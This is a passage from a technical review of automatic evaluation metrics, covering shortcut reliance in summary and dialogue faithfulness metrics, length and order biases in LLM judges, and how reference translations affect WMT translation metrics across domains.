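Durmus and colleagues tested two learned metrics for faithfulness, FactCC and DAE, both based on entailment. FactCC was trained on article sentences that a program had altered, some in ways that changed the meaning. DAE checks each grammatical relation between words in the summary, and its developers also collected human annotations for it.

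For comparison, Durmus and colleagues used two measures of overlap with the article. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the article, and density is the average length of the passages the summary copies. A ten-word summary copied in one piece has a density of 10, and one assembled from two five-word pieces has a density of 5. Both have a coverage of 100%.

The ratings came from the same 16-system collection that Scialom and colleagues had used to test QuestEval. For single summaries, FactCC had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. If DAE and density were related only because both track faithfulness as people rated it, their correlation should be roughly 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.14. The actual correlation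 of 0.76 is about five times as high.

Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems. They repeated the test within a group of systems they called "abstractive faithful", with human ratings above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. These systems mostly wrote their own sentences and seldom got facts wrong, like the best summarisers of the time.

| Metric | All pairs, % correct | Pairs within the strong group, % correct |
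|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.01 | 40.45 |
| DAE | 80.39 | 37.88 |
| FactCC | 78.87 | 38.26 |
| Coverage | 56.54 | 26.60 |

The learned metrics' accuracies fall along with density's, as in the invented example. Random error in the metrics or the ratings would pull the accuracies towards 50%, but these are below 50%, so more copying seems to have gone with slightly lower faithfulness within the strong group. However, the group is only part of a set of 16 systems, and the pairs overlap, so chance may explain some of this. Durmus and colleagues report the correlations with density over all the systems, not within the group, so the second condition is plausible but not directly tested.

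### Length and perplexity in dialogue

For dialogue, the surface properties were the length of the reply and its perplexity under GPT-2. Neither depends on the conversation, so a perfectly irrelevant reply can have a good value on both. Durmus and colleagues compared them with three learned metrics on three datasets. DialogRPT learned from upvotes and replies on Reddit, MAUDE learned to distinguish real replies from corrupted ones, and USL-H combines models of three aspects of quality. The table gives Spearman correlations:

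| Dataset | Metric | With people | With perplexity | With length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | DialogRPT | −0.033 | −0.017 | 0.086 |
| PersonaChat | MAUDE | 0.303 | 0.373 | −0.089 |
| PersonaChat | USL-H | 0.496 | 0.092 | 0.506 |
| TopicalChat | DialogRPT | 0.117 | −0.011 | 0.272 |
| TopicalChat | MAUDE | 0.135 | 0.243 | −0.191 |
| TopicalChat | USL-H | 0.318 | 0.037 | 0.359 |
| DailyDialog | DialogRPT | 0.025 | −0.182 | 0.359 |
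| DailyDialog | MAUDE | −0.074 | −0.076 | 0.102 |
| DailyDialog | USL-H | 0.094 | 0.048 | −0.208 |

In every row, the metric correlates more strongly in absolute value with one of the surface properties than with human ratings. A simple combination of length and perplexity predicted human ratings significantly better than all three metrics on TopicalChat and came close to USL-H on PersonaChat. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H, whose correlation with human ratings was only 0.094.

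The evidence is weaker for dialogue than for summaries. On PersonaChat, USL-H correlates only 0.01 more strongly with length than with human judgments. Its correlation with length is positive on two datasets and negative on the third, so it cannot simply be rewarding long replies. It may be responding to something else that correlates with length in some datasets.

The results were clearer when Durmus and colleagues looked at whether replies agreed with a Wikipedia passage given to the system. Coverage and density each predicted the human judgements significantly better than USL-H (0.298) or a purpose-built entailment metric (0.373). USL-H and the entailment metric both correlated with density at about 0.51.

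### Training a metric to ignore copying

Durmus and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut with adversarial training. Their metric has an encoder, which turns the article and summary into a numerical representation, and two smaller parts that use the representation. One predicts whether the summary is faithful, and the other predicts its density. The density predictor learns to do its job as well as possible, but the encoder learns to make that job hard:

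encoder's loss = faithfulness loss − λ × density loss

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the representation should contain the information the metric needs to judge faithfulness and little about how much the summary copies.

The correlation with density fell to 0.28. Accuracy rose to 85.27% over all pairs and to 59.20% within the strong group. The same model without the density predictor had reached 77.85% and 27.70%, so the adversarial part accounts for the gain. Still, 59.20% is not far above chance, and the test used the same 16 systems that had exposed the problem. The method also removes only a shortcut that someone has already identified, so a metric trained to ignore density could still learn to use length.

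### Faithfulness metrics tested since 2024

Later metrics are trained on more varied data, but the shortcuts remain. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small network to predict human judgements of faithfulness from surface features alone, such as the summary's word overlap with the source and the ratio of their lengths. They called a summary easy if the network was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse on the hard summaries. Mistaken human labels probably explain some of the decline, since summaries with such labels would tend to end up in the hard group.

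Ramprasad and Wallace's other experiments do not have this problem. When people corrected the factual errors in summaries, QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve. Scores from four other metrics rose when Ramprasad and Wallace added a sentence that only asserted that the summary was consistent with the document. The average gain was 0.10 to 0.15, about the same as from a real correction. In an extreme case, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

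An LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, hardly reacted to the empty sentence and did respond to corrections. Its weakness was instead a reliance on prior knowledge. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was an ordinary factual article, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted common knowledge.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries in ways meant to preserve their accuracy. For court judgments, the average scores were:

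| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | With an unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Adding a sentence from the source to the summaries raised four of the six scores noticeably. Averaging over sentences explains most of the increase. The summaries have 4.2 sentences on average, so adding a sentence that scores 1 would raise SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to (4.2 × 0.38 + 1)/5.2 = 0.50, close to the observed 0.48. Paraphrasing lowered three scores, although a check with an inference model found contradictions in only 0.4% of the paraphrases. AlignScore gave even the original, expert-written summaries of science-fiction stories an average of only 0.18. UniEval and MiniCheck were much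 less sensitive to copying and rewording.

Scores from those two metrics did fall sharply after edits that introduced negations, from 0.84 to 0.40 for MiniCheck and from 0.82 to 0.39 for UniEval. Mujahid and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but many of the edits seem to have changed the meaning. In their example, the edit changed a summary's statement that certain neural networks learn from observations to say that they do not. The inference model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of these edits, so the low scores may have been correct.

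Word overlap is also becoming less useful as a shortcut, because errors are getting subtler. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) studies answers to questions about financial documents. In earlier data, the median share of an answer's word sequences that also occurred in the document was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for unfaithful ones. In a new dataset, where the errors are small edits to correct answers, the averages are 0.321 and 0.271. Overlap would therefore be much less useful there for telling faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

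### Length and order in LLM judges of summaries

LLM judges have their own surface preferences. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The judges included DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer.

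Zarei and colleagues then had the summarisers revise each text until it was within 10% of a set length. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, down from 74%. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the original preference for longer summaries was mistaken, since a longer summary may contain more of the important content. But a developer who compares two systems without controlling for length may mainly be measuring which one writes more.

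When the summaries were nearly equal in length, the order of presentation mattered more. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Detecting this bias requires no human ratings, because the order cannot affect which summary is better. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second more often. Most judges favoured the summary next to the article.

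Letting judges declare a tie and having them analyse each summary before comparing them reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. The judges then found a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and mostly called the summaries equal. These verdicts are less misleading, but the developer often can't use them to decide which summary is better.

Judges may also favour a machine's style. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human and machine summaries of about 100 words. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and most chose the machine summary more often when the two shared less wording. Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but they had no human ratings of the pairs. Zarei and colleagues note that people, too, often prefer machine summaries to the references in news datasets.

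### Length in LLM judges of conversations

People also favour longer replies. On spoken conversations with AI systems, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of +17.3% for LLM judges and +12.9% for human judges. An LLM judge can therefore agree more often with people by favouring longer replies, whether or not the length makes them better.

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, compared judges directly with length, much as Durmus and colleagues had done for older metrics. They used recorded conversations between strangers, whose participants had rated how well they went, and phone calls in which people booked or changed flights with an AI system or a human agent. The judges were open models with up to 30 billion parameters, far from the strongest of 2026. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which each method picked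 the conversation people preferred:

| Comparison | Length alone | Best judge | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers: most against least successful | 83.2 | 94.3 | – |
| Strangers: ordinary pairs | 61.3 | 66.4 | – |
| Flight calls: completing the task | 65.0 | 64.7 | 84.2 |
| Flight calls: sounding human | 60.4 | 67.2 | 86.7 |

Each row of the table shows the best result from several models and prompts, which favors the judges. They do well on the extremes, but they beat length by only about five points on ordinary pairs and do not beat it at all on task completion. The study does not measure whether the judges rely on length, but it shows that length would be an unreliable shortcut, because the rule behind the "length alone" column is different for the two kinds of conversation. Strangers who enjoy talking to each other talk for longer, so the rule picks the longer conversation,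 but for the calls it picks the shorter one because someone booking a flight wants to finish quickly.

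## Translation scored with and without a human reference

Translation has more references to work with than summarization or conversation, where they are often too few or too arbitrary to be useful. WMT has collected human translations and ratings for many years, so developers can build two versions of a metric, one that uses a reference and one that doesn't, and test both on the same outputs.

### The same metric built two ways

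COMET22, a learned metric from 2022, takes the source, the output and the reference as input. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each text into a list of numbers, and another part of the network combines the three lists into a score. The training data were human ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019 and one other collection.

COMETKiwi22 was trained on the same ratings but takes only the source and the output, which it processes together. It also starts from a different language model, InfoXLM, so the two metrics differ in more than their use of a reference.

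MetricX-25, Google's entry in the 2025 contest, allows a cleaner comparison because Google submitted one version that takes a reference and one that does not, both built on the same model. As Lavie and colleagues describe it, Google trained Gemma 3 12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to return a number instead of text. The training used ratings from 2015 to 2023. The submission paper is *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025).

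GEMBA and TASER are LLM judges, so they need no training on ratings. The 2025 version of GEMBA prompts GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, to score the translation. TASER uses o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers. Giving such a judge a reference only requires adding it to the prompt. The contest included TASER both with and without references, but GEMBA only without them. Lavie and colleagues also tested 12 general-purpose language models, using one fixed prompt that contained no examples or references.

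### How people rated the translations

WMT used two rating procedures in 2025, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and ESA. In MQM, annotators mark errors and a formula computes the score from them. For example, "I don't speak Spanish!" is a mistranslation of "Non parliamo italiano". If an annotator marked "I" as a minor error (−1) and "Spanish" as a major error (−5), the translation would score −6. Each further error lowers the score, so a long passage can score much worse than a short one of similar quality.

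In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors without classifying them by type, then score the translation on a slider where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Marking the errors makes them read closely, but the slider alone determines the score, so two people could mark the same two errors in the example and give it 25 and 40.

Slider scores vary a lot between people. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Because annotators differ, WMT collected two ESA ratings of each translation in 2025. The second set arrived late, so most of the published results use only the first.

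WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for two, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean. A learned metric has to predict whichever kind of score it will be tested on, so Google's developers labelled each of MetricX-25's training examples with its type of rating. To teach it to predict ESA scores, they used direct assessment, an older kind of rating in which people gave a translation one number without marking errors.

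In 2026, annotators used a variant called contrastive ESA, in which they saw three systems' translations of the same passage at once, along with the surrounding document (WMT, 2026). This should make their scores more consistent within a passage, where metrics are used to choose between translations.

### The reference's contribution in 2025

The 2025 evaluation compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems in each. For the 14 pairs that had references, Lavie and colleagues averaged two measures of agreement with human judgments. The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy, on which uninformative scores get about 0.5. The segment-level measure is how often the rater and the human annotator agree on which of two translations of the same source is better. A tie counts as agreement only if both have a tie, and the rater's scores count as tied when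 the difference between them is within a threshold set in the evaluation.

| Metric | Version | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| TASER | without | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.666 |
| MetricX-25 | with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.633 |
| MetricX-25 | without | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.602 |
| COMET22 | with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
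| COMETKiwi22 | without | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |

The version with a reference performs better in every comparison. Averaged over both levels, the difference is about 0.03 for TASER and MetricX-25 and 0.12 for the COMET metrics. But the reference probably contributes less than these differences suggest.

COMET22's model and COMETKiwi22 can also be compared without references, on the two language pairs that had none, English to Italian and English to Maasai. Another team had entered a metric called baseCOMET, which is evidently the same model as COMET22, since their averages on the other 14 pairs are identical. On the two pairs without references, baseCOMET averaged 0.549 and COMETKiwi22 averaged 0.501. COMET22's model therefore led by 0.048 even without a human reference, about two fifths of its 0.119 lead on the other pairs.

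The same check casts more doubt on the TASER comparison. The version of TASER meant to use references averaged 0.633 on the two language pairs that had none, against 0.601 for the version without references. This difference of 0.032 is the same as on the 14 pairs with references, so something other than the references, such as the wording of the prompt, may explain much of TASER's apparent gain from them. Two language pairs are too few to settle the question.

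MetricX-25 has less of this problem because both versions start from the same model. Adding a reference raised its score by 0.046 at the system level and 0.015 at the segment level. However, some translation systems had been tuned by their developers on metrics of this kind. Without those systems, the reference made almost no difference at the system level, where the two versions scored 0.749 and 0.747.

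Older learned metrics are weak without references. Kanojia and colleagues ran three of them on 25,824 translations that people had rated at WMT in 2025. Given two translations of the same source, MetricX-24 picked the better one 58.3% of the time, CometKiwi-XL 56.6% and xCOMET-XL 55.9%. The metrics' average Kendall correlations with the human ranking of systems were 0.29, 0.17 and 0.12, which correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 65%, 59% and 56%.

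### Strong judges beat references only at the system level

The best system-level result in 2025 was 0.849, from GPT-4.1 prompted as a judge without references. TASER scored 0.846 with references, a statistical tie. Claude 4 and GEMBA, also without references, scored 0.833 and 0.811. The best metric that only compares the output with the reference was YiSi-1, at 0.791. It matches words by the similarity of their numerical representations and gives rarer words more weight.

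At the segment level, simple comparison with a reference worked best:

| Metric | References | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| GEMBA | none | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25 | none | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 0.489 | 0.849 |
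| Claude 4 | none | 0.352 | 0.833 |

The good system-level scores of string-matching metrics like chrF surprised Lavie and colleagues, because trained metrics had outperformed string matching in recent years. They checked whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible, but ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost the same results. They suggest other possible reasons: the 2025 source texts were deliberately difficult and much longer than before, there were fewer of them per language pair, and the languages and translation quality varied more.

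The choice of passages may also have helped chrF. To save effort, WMT had people rate only the half of the passages whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. These passages contain more differences that chrF can detect than a random sample would.

The judges may score low at the segment level partly because they give many translations the same score. If a judge gives ten outputs an 85, it hasn't ranked them, and the evaluation can add ties to a metric's scores but cannot break them. Annotators seldom gave ties, so a probe metric that gave every translation of a source the same score agreed with them only 19% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of passages removes the ties, which would explain why Claude 4 did so badly on individual passages but so well on whole systems.

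### The results from 2026

WMT changed its segment-level measure in 2026 to one that penalises ties much less. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed it under the name Pairwise Difference Pearson. For every pair of outputs a and b for the same source, one computes

metric difference = metric(a) − metric(b)

human difference = human(a) − human(b)

and then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences over all sources. Suppose people score two outputs 80 and 78, and a judge gives both 85. The 2025 measure counts that as a failure. The new one is hardly affected, since the human difference is only 2 points. If people had scored them 80 and 20, the judge's tie would cost much more.

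*Hy-MT3* reprints part of the results table from the 2026 findings by Lavie and others. It covers eight language pairs that the organisers gave priority:

| Evaluator | References | Segment level | System level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | none | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 | yes | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
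| COMET22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | yes | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly, on Llama 3.3 70B | none | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi22 | none | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

Judges that work without references now lead at both the system and segment levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of these judges, finished slightly ahead of bytepop_pro10, an ensemble that used references. String matching no longer leads at the segment level, where chrF scored 0.601 and Gemini scored 0.736.

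Better models account for at least some of the change. On the same new measure, the judge running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.510, below chrF. This also contradicts the statement in *Hy-MT3* that all evaluators built on language models clearly beat conventional metrics. Model size doesn't seem to be the only factor either, since the subtitle of the findings is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

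Among the older metrics, COMET22 still led COMETKiwi22 by 0.138 at the system level, compared with 0.183 in 2025. The combined gap of 0.161 is not comparable with the 0.119 in 2025, because the increase reflects a new segment-level measure. The reprinted results do not include any recent metric both with and without a reference, so they cannot show how much a reference would have added to Gemini's judgements.

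More elaborate instructions for the judge made little difference. Tencent's TransRubric prompts a language model to list each problem in a translation, with its type and severity, before scoring it. When Tencent ran it without references on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the average rose from 0.830 to 0.832.

The 2026 references were also made differently, as WMT announced. Professionals had previously translated the source from scratch, but the new references were either machine translations that people had corrected or translations that a program had generated and selected. A corrected machine translation probably keeps much of its original wording, so a metric like chrF may favour the system that produced the draft and any system with similar wording.

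### When the reference is worse than the output

A reference-based metric penalises an output for differing from the reference. This makes sense if the reference is the better translation, but the metric also penalises differences that make the output better.

WMT's annotators rate the human reference alongside the systems' outputs, so its quality can be measured in the same way. In 2025, the reference was alone in the top group for five language pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic. It ranked much lower for three others, at about 10th of 19 for English to Russian, 12th of 19 for English to Chinese and 10th of 21 for Czech to German.

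Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average system-level agreement with people in the two groups. A negative number means that the metric did worse where the references ranked low:

| Metric | Uses the reference | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| COMET22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | no | +0.137 |
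| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

The five largest losses were all in metrics that compare the output only with the reference. COMET22, which also uses the source, lost much less.

The gains in the last three rows cannot come from the references, because these judges never received them. The two groups differ in language as well as in reference quality. Russian, Chinese and German are among the languages with the most training text, and small models probably judge them better than Estonian or Icelandic.

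A low-ranked reference isn't necessarily a poor translation, either. It can rank tenth because nine systems translate that language extremely well. Good systems that are close in quality are also harder to rank, which would hurt every metric. GPT-4.1, which used no reference, lost 0.030, so a similar part of YiSi-1's loss may have nothing to do with references. Reference quality would still have to explain most of the 0.163.

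References written by machines carry the same risk. For the 2026 substitutes, Kanojia and colleagues' program selected 55% of the texts from open models and 44% from the two closed ones, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It selected TranslateGemma-27B most often, for 809 of the 3,277 documents. Using these texts as references would penalise a stronger system wherever it improved on the smaller model's wording.

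### Planting errors in references

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tracked how the human reference ranked in the WMT campaigns that used MQM. In 2022 and 2023, it came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of the three pairs. It was second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two English to German references were sixth and ninth of 19.

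Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. These error rates indicate quality less well than the ranks do. For English to Chinese in 2022, annotators marked errors in 86% of segments but still ranked the reference first of 13. The 2024 result also does not hold for every language, since the human translation alone ranked first in five language pairs in 2025.

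To find out how metrics respond to errors in a reference, Kim and colleagues took 705 English passages with carefully corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean. They damaged each reference in seven ways, scored the same machine translation against the clean and the damaged version, and counted how often the damaged one gave a higher score. A metric that is robust to such errors should almost never do this. The percentages are averages over the three languages:

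| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fragments left in English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole passage in another language | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Neighbouring passage instead of the right one | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring passage added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Negation added or removed | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Names replaced with other names | 98 | 95 | 27 | 23 |

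Most types of damage lowered the score almost every time. The trained metrics had some trouble with references in the wrong language, presumably because their multilingual models give similar representations to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Kanojia and colleagues' selection had a similar failure, in which fluent Russian was accepted as Kazakh.

Swapping names in the reference seems to severely distort chrF and BERTScore, but the effect is suspiciously large. In one example, "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" becomes "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". An output with the right name then matches fewer characters of the reference, so its chrF score should fall a little. Instead, chrF rose by 43 points on average. The rise was largest, at 49 points, for references with the fewest swapped names, and was 33 points for those with the most.

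Changing a few names cannot raise the overlap by so much, so the rest of the wording must be much closer to the machine translation in the altered references than in the clean ones. GPT-5.5 generated the altered references, and it may have rewritten more than the names or started from a different text. The 98% is therefore poor evidence about how chrF handles a wrong name.

The same problem probably made the trained metrics look worse than they are. Although the altered references seem to have been closer to the output, both trained metrics gave them lower scores on average, and the altered reference scored higher than the original only about a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects swapped names is therefore too strong for these two metrics. They are less reliable when few names change, however. In the group with the fewest swaps, the altered reference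 scored higher 38% of the time with xCOMET and 30% with MetricX-24. Real references resemble this group, since 87% of the segments with an annotated name error contain just one.

Damaging the references had a limited effect on system rankings. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) with clean and with damaged references. For five of the seven types of damage, at most two pairs changed order. Swapped names reversed six to eight pairs for chrF, depending on the language, but only one to three for xCOMET and MetricX-24. References in the wrong language reversed three or four pairs for xCOMET and MetricX-24. Errors in actual references are less frequent than these planted ones, so they should usually change a ranking less.

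Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect with errors that nobody had planted. English to German in 2024 had two human references. They treated the second as a translation to be scored, kept the 288 segments in which annotators had found no error in it, and scored it against the first. These are the average scores when the first reference was also free of marked errors and when it was not:

| Metric | Uses the first reference | First reference clean (73 segments) | First reference flawed (215 segments) |
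|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 59.9 | 52.2 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.961 | 0.910 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | no | 0.963 | 0.895 |

The comparison cannot show how much the flawed reference lowered the scores in the last column. The translation being scored had no marked errors in either group, but CometKiwi's score also fell, even though it never received the first reference. Segments on which the first translator made mistakes are probably harder, and metrics give lower scores to translations of hard text.

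### When a reference is worth the cost

A reference is most likely to help when the judge knows the language poorly. Small judges did much worse in the group that includes Estonian and Icelandic than in the group with Russian and Chinese, so they needed a reference more in the first group. The reference was also more trustworthy there, because human translators still beat every system. For English to Chinese, where the reference ranked around 12th, a strong judge may do better with the source alone.

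A developer who can only run chrF or YiSi-1 needs a reference translation. These metrics are still useful for ranking systems. In 2026, chrF's system-level agreement was 0.890, only 0.034 below the best judge's, and it used a tiny fraction of the computation. The judge's advantage is much larger for scoring individual passages.

A reference can also make small improvements easier to detect. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be before there is an 80% chance that people would find a statistically significant difference between the systems. They compared this with the difference needed for an 80% chance that the metric's own scores differ significantly:

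| Metric | Difference needed for a significant human result | Difference needed for a significant metric result |
|---|---|---|
| TASER with reference | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| TASER without | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | 2.3 | 0.52 |
| MetricX-25 without | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |

The threshold for people is a gain of 4.2 TASER points with a reference and 5.1 without one. For MetricX-25, the reference hardly changes the threshold. The second column misleads developers more often. If a new version gains 2 TASER points, it is probably better according to a significance test on TASER's scores, but the gain is well below the threshold for people, with or without a reference. These thresholds pool 14 language pairs and do not replace a test on the developer's own data.

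When evaluators are unsure of a reference's quality, they can score the output both with and without it. Kim and colleagues tested whether a large gap between the two scores reveals a damaged reference. A randomly chosen damaged reference produced a larger gap than a clean one with probability 0.85 to 0.88 when it contained leftover source text or belonged to a neighbouring passage. Guessing would give 0.5, and xCOMET's gap did no better than that for swapped names, at 0.52.

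Averaging the scores computed with and without a reference does not help, because the reference-free score is the same whichever reference is used and so cannot change which reference gives the higher score. Taking the lower score reduced xCOMET's failures on swapped names from 38% to 21%, but mostly by ignoring the reference, since the reference-free score was the lower one in 55% to 80% of segments.

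Other systems' translations can also replace part of what a reference provides. The metric COMETpoly-cand2 takes the source, the output and two alternative machine translations, which require only computation to produce. It averaged 0.566 in 2025, about halfway between COMETKiwi22 at 0.505 and COMET22 at 0.624. A version with one alternative reached 0.554. Part of COMETpoly-cand2's advantage over COMETKiwi22 may come from its underlying language model, which is the same as COMET22's.

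## Translation metrics in unfamiliar domains and languages

The learned metrics that did poorly at WMT in 2025 were trained mostly on ratings from earlier WMT contests, which lean towards news and widely spoken languages. A hospital translating medical texts, or a charity working in Maasai, needs to score translations that may differ from that training data in several ways.

Text from an unfamiliar domain may contain words and errors that are rare in a metric's training data. Translating "1.3 degrees" as "1,300 degrees" could harm a patient, but it changes only a few characters of an otherwise good sentence. A metric trained mainly on examples of clumsy phrasing may barely lower its score for this error.

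The distribution of translation quality may also differ between the training data and the new text. Suppose most translations in the training data had one or two small errors, while most of the new ones are perfect but a few are dangerous. A metric trained to minimise squared error tends to assign the average training score to translations whose quality it can't predict. That score is too low for most of the new translations and much too high for the dangerous ones.

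Finally, a metric can learn a bias against a whole language. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics are likely to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few ratings. If a metric subtracts 10 points from the score of every Maasai translation, it still ranks Maasai systems correctly. But a publisher that accepts only translations scoring above 80 would reject a Maasai translation that deserves 85.

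### A test on medical abstracts

The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics contest called trained metrics robust to different domains. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim on summaries of medical papers, which 21 systems had translated for a 2021 contest. Linguists with medical experience marked errors in about 25,000 translated segments across 11 translation directions. Professionals also wrote new reference translations, which other linguists checked and corrected.

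The errors differed from those in WMT's 2022 data:

| | WMT 2022 | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Segments without errors | 45% | 72% |
| Average score of a segment with errors | −4.1 | −7.6 |
| Share of errors in accuracy | 44% | 18% |
| Share of errors in fluency | 47% | 66% |
| Share of errors in terminology | 6% | 10% |

The average scores over all segments are almost the same, at −2.3 (0.55 × −4.1) for WMT and −2.1 (0.28 × −7.6) for the medical text. But the medical errors are in fewer segments and are more serious.

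Zouhar and colleagues then compared metrics trained on ratings with metrics without such training. The table gives each metric's Kendall correlation with the human scores of individual segments. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and Prism-src uses the probability that a translation model assigns to the output given the source. COMET-QE is the reference-free version of COMET.

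| Metric | References | Trained on ratings | WMT | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | no | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF | yes | no | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| TER | yes | no | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | yes | no | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Prism-src | none | no | 0.121 | 0.267 |
| COMET, direct assessment, 2021 | yes | yes | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| COMET, MQM, 2021 | yes | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET-QE, 2021 | none | yes | 0.294 | 0.205 |

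The correlations in the two columns are not directly comparable, because they also depend on which systems took part and how much their quality varied. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. These three have no trained parameters, so the team assumed that a change of domain would not affect them. On average, the seven metrics trained on ratings led by 0.145 on WMT text and by 0.051 on medical text, a drop of about two thirds.

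However, the size of this drop depends heavily on the baseline. The lead falls from 0.146 to 0.120 against TER alone, but from 0.152 to 0.007 against BLEU alone. The two baselines moved in opposite directions between the datasets, so the domain must have affected at least one of them. The lead shrinks for most choices of baseline, but "two thirds" is a rough figure.

COMET remained the best metric on medical text in absolute terms, with a correlation of 0.284. The reference-free results changed more. COMET-QE fell slightly below BLEU, while Prism-src rose from last place among the metrics in the table to second. Someone who used the WMT results to choose between these two reference-free metrics would have picked the worse one for medical text.

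### Whether vocabulary is to blame

Unfamiliar words are probably not the main explanation. Zouhar and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap as the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. The overlap was 0.359 between news and medical text, about the same as the 0.349 between news and e-commerce, a domain already in the WMT test.

They also trained COMET's underlying language model further on medical text before training the metric on ratings. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same language model, but not COMET. The weakness therefore seems to come from what COMET learns from the ratings. COMET did not get sharply worse on medical text with more training on WMT ratings, so it had not started out good at scoring such text and then lost that ability.

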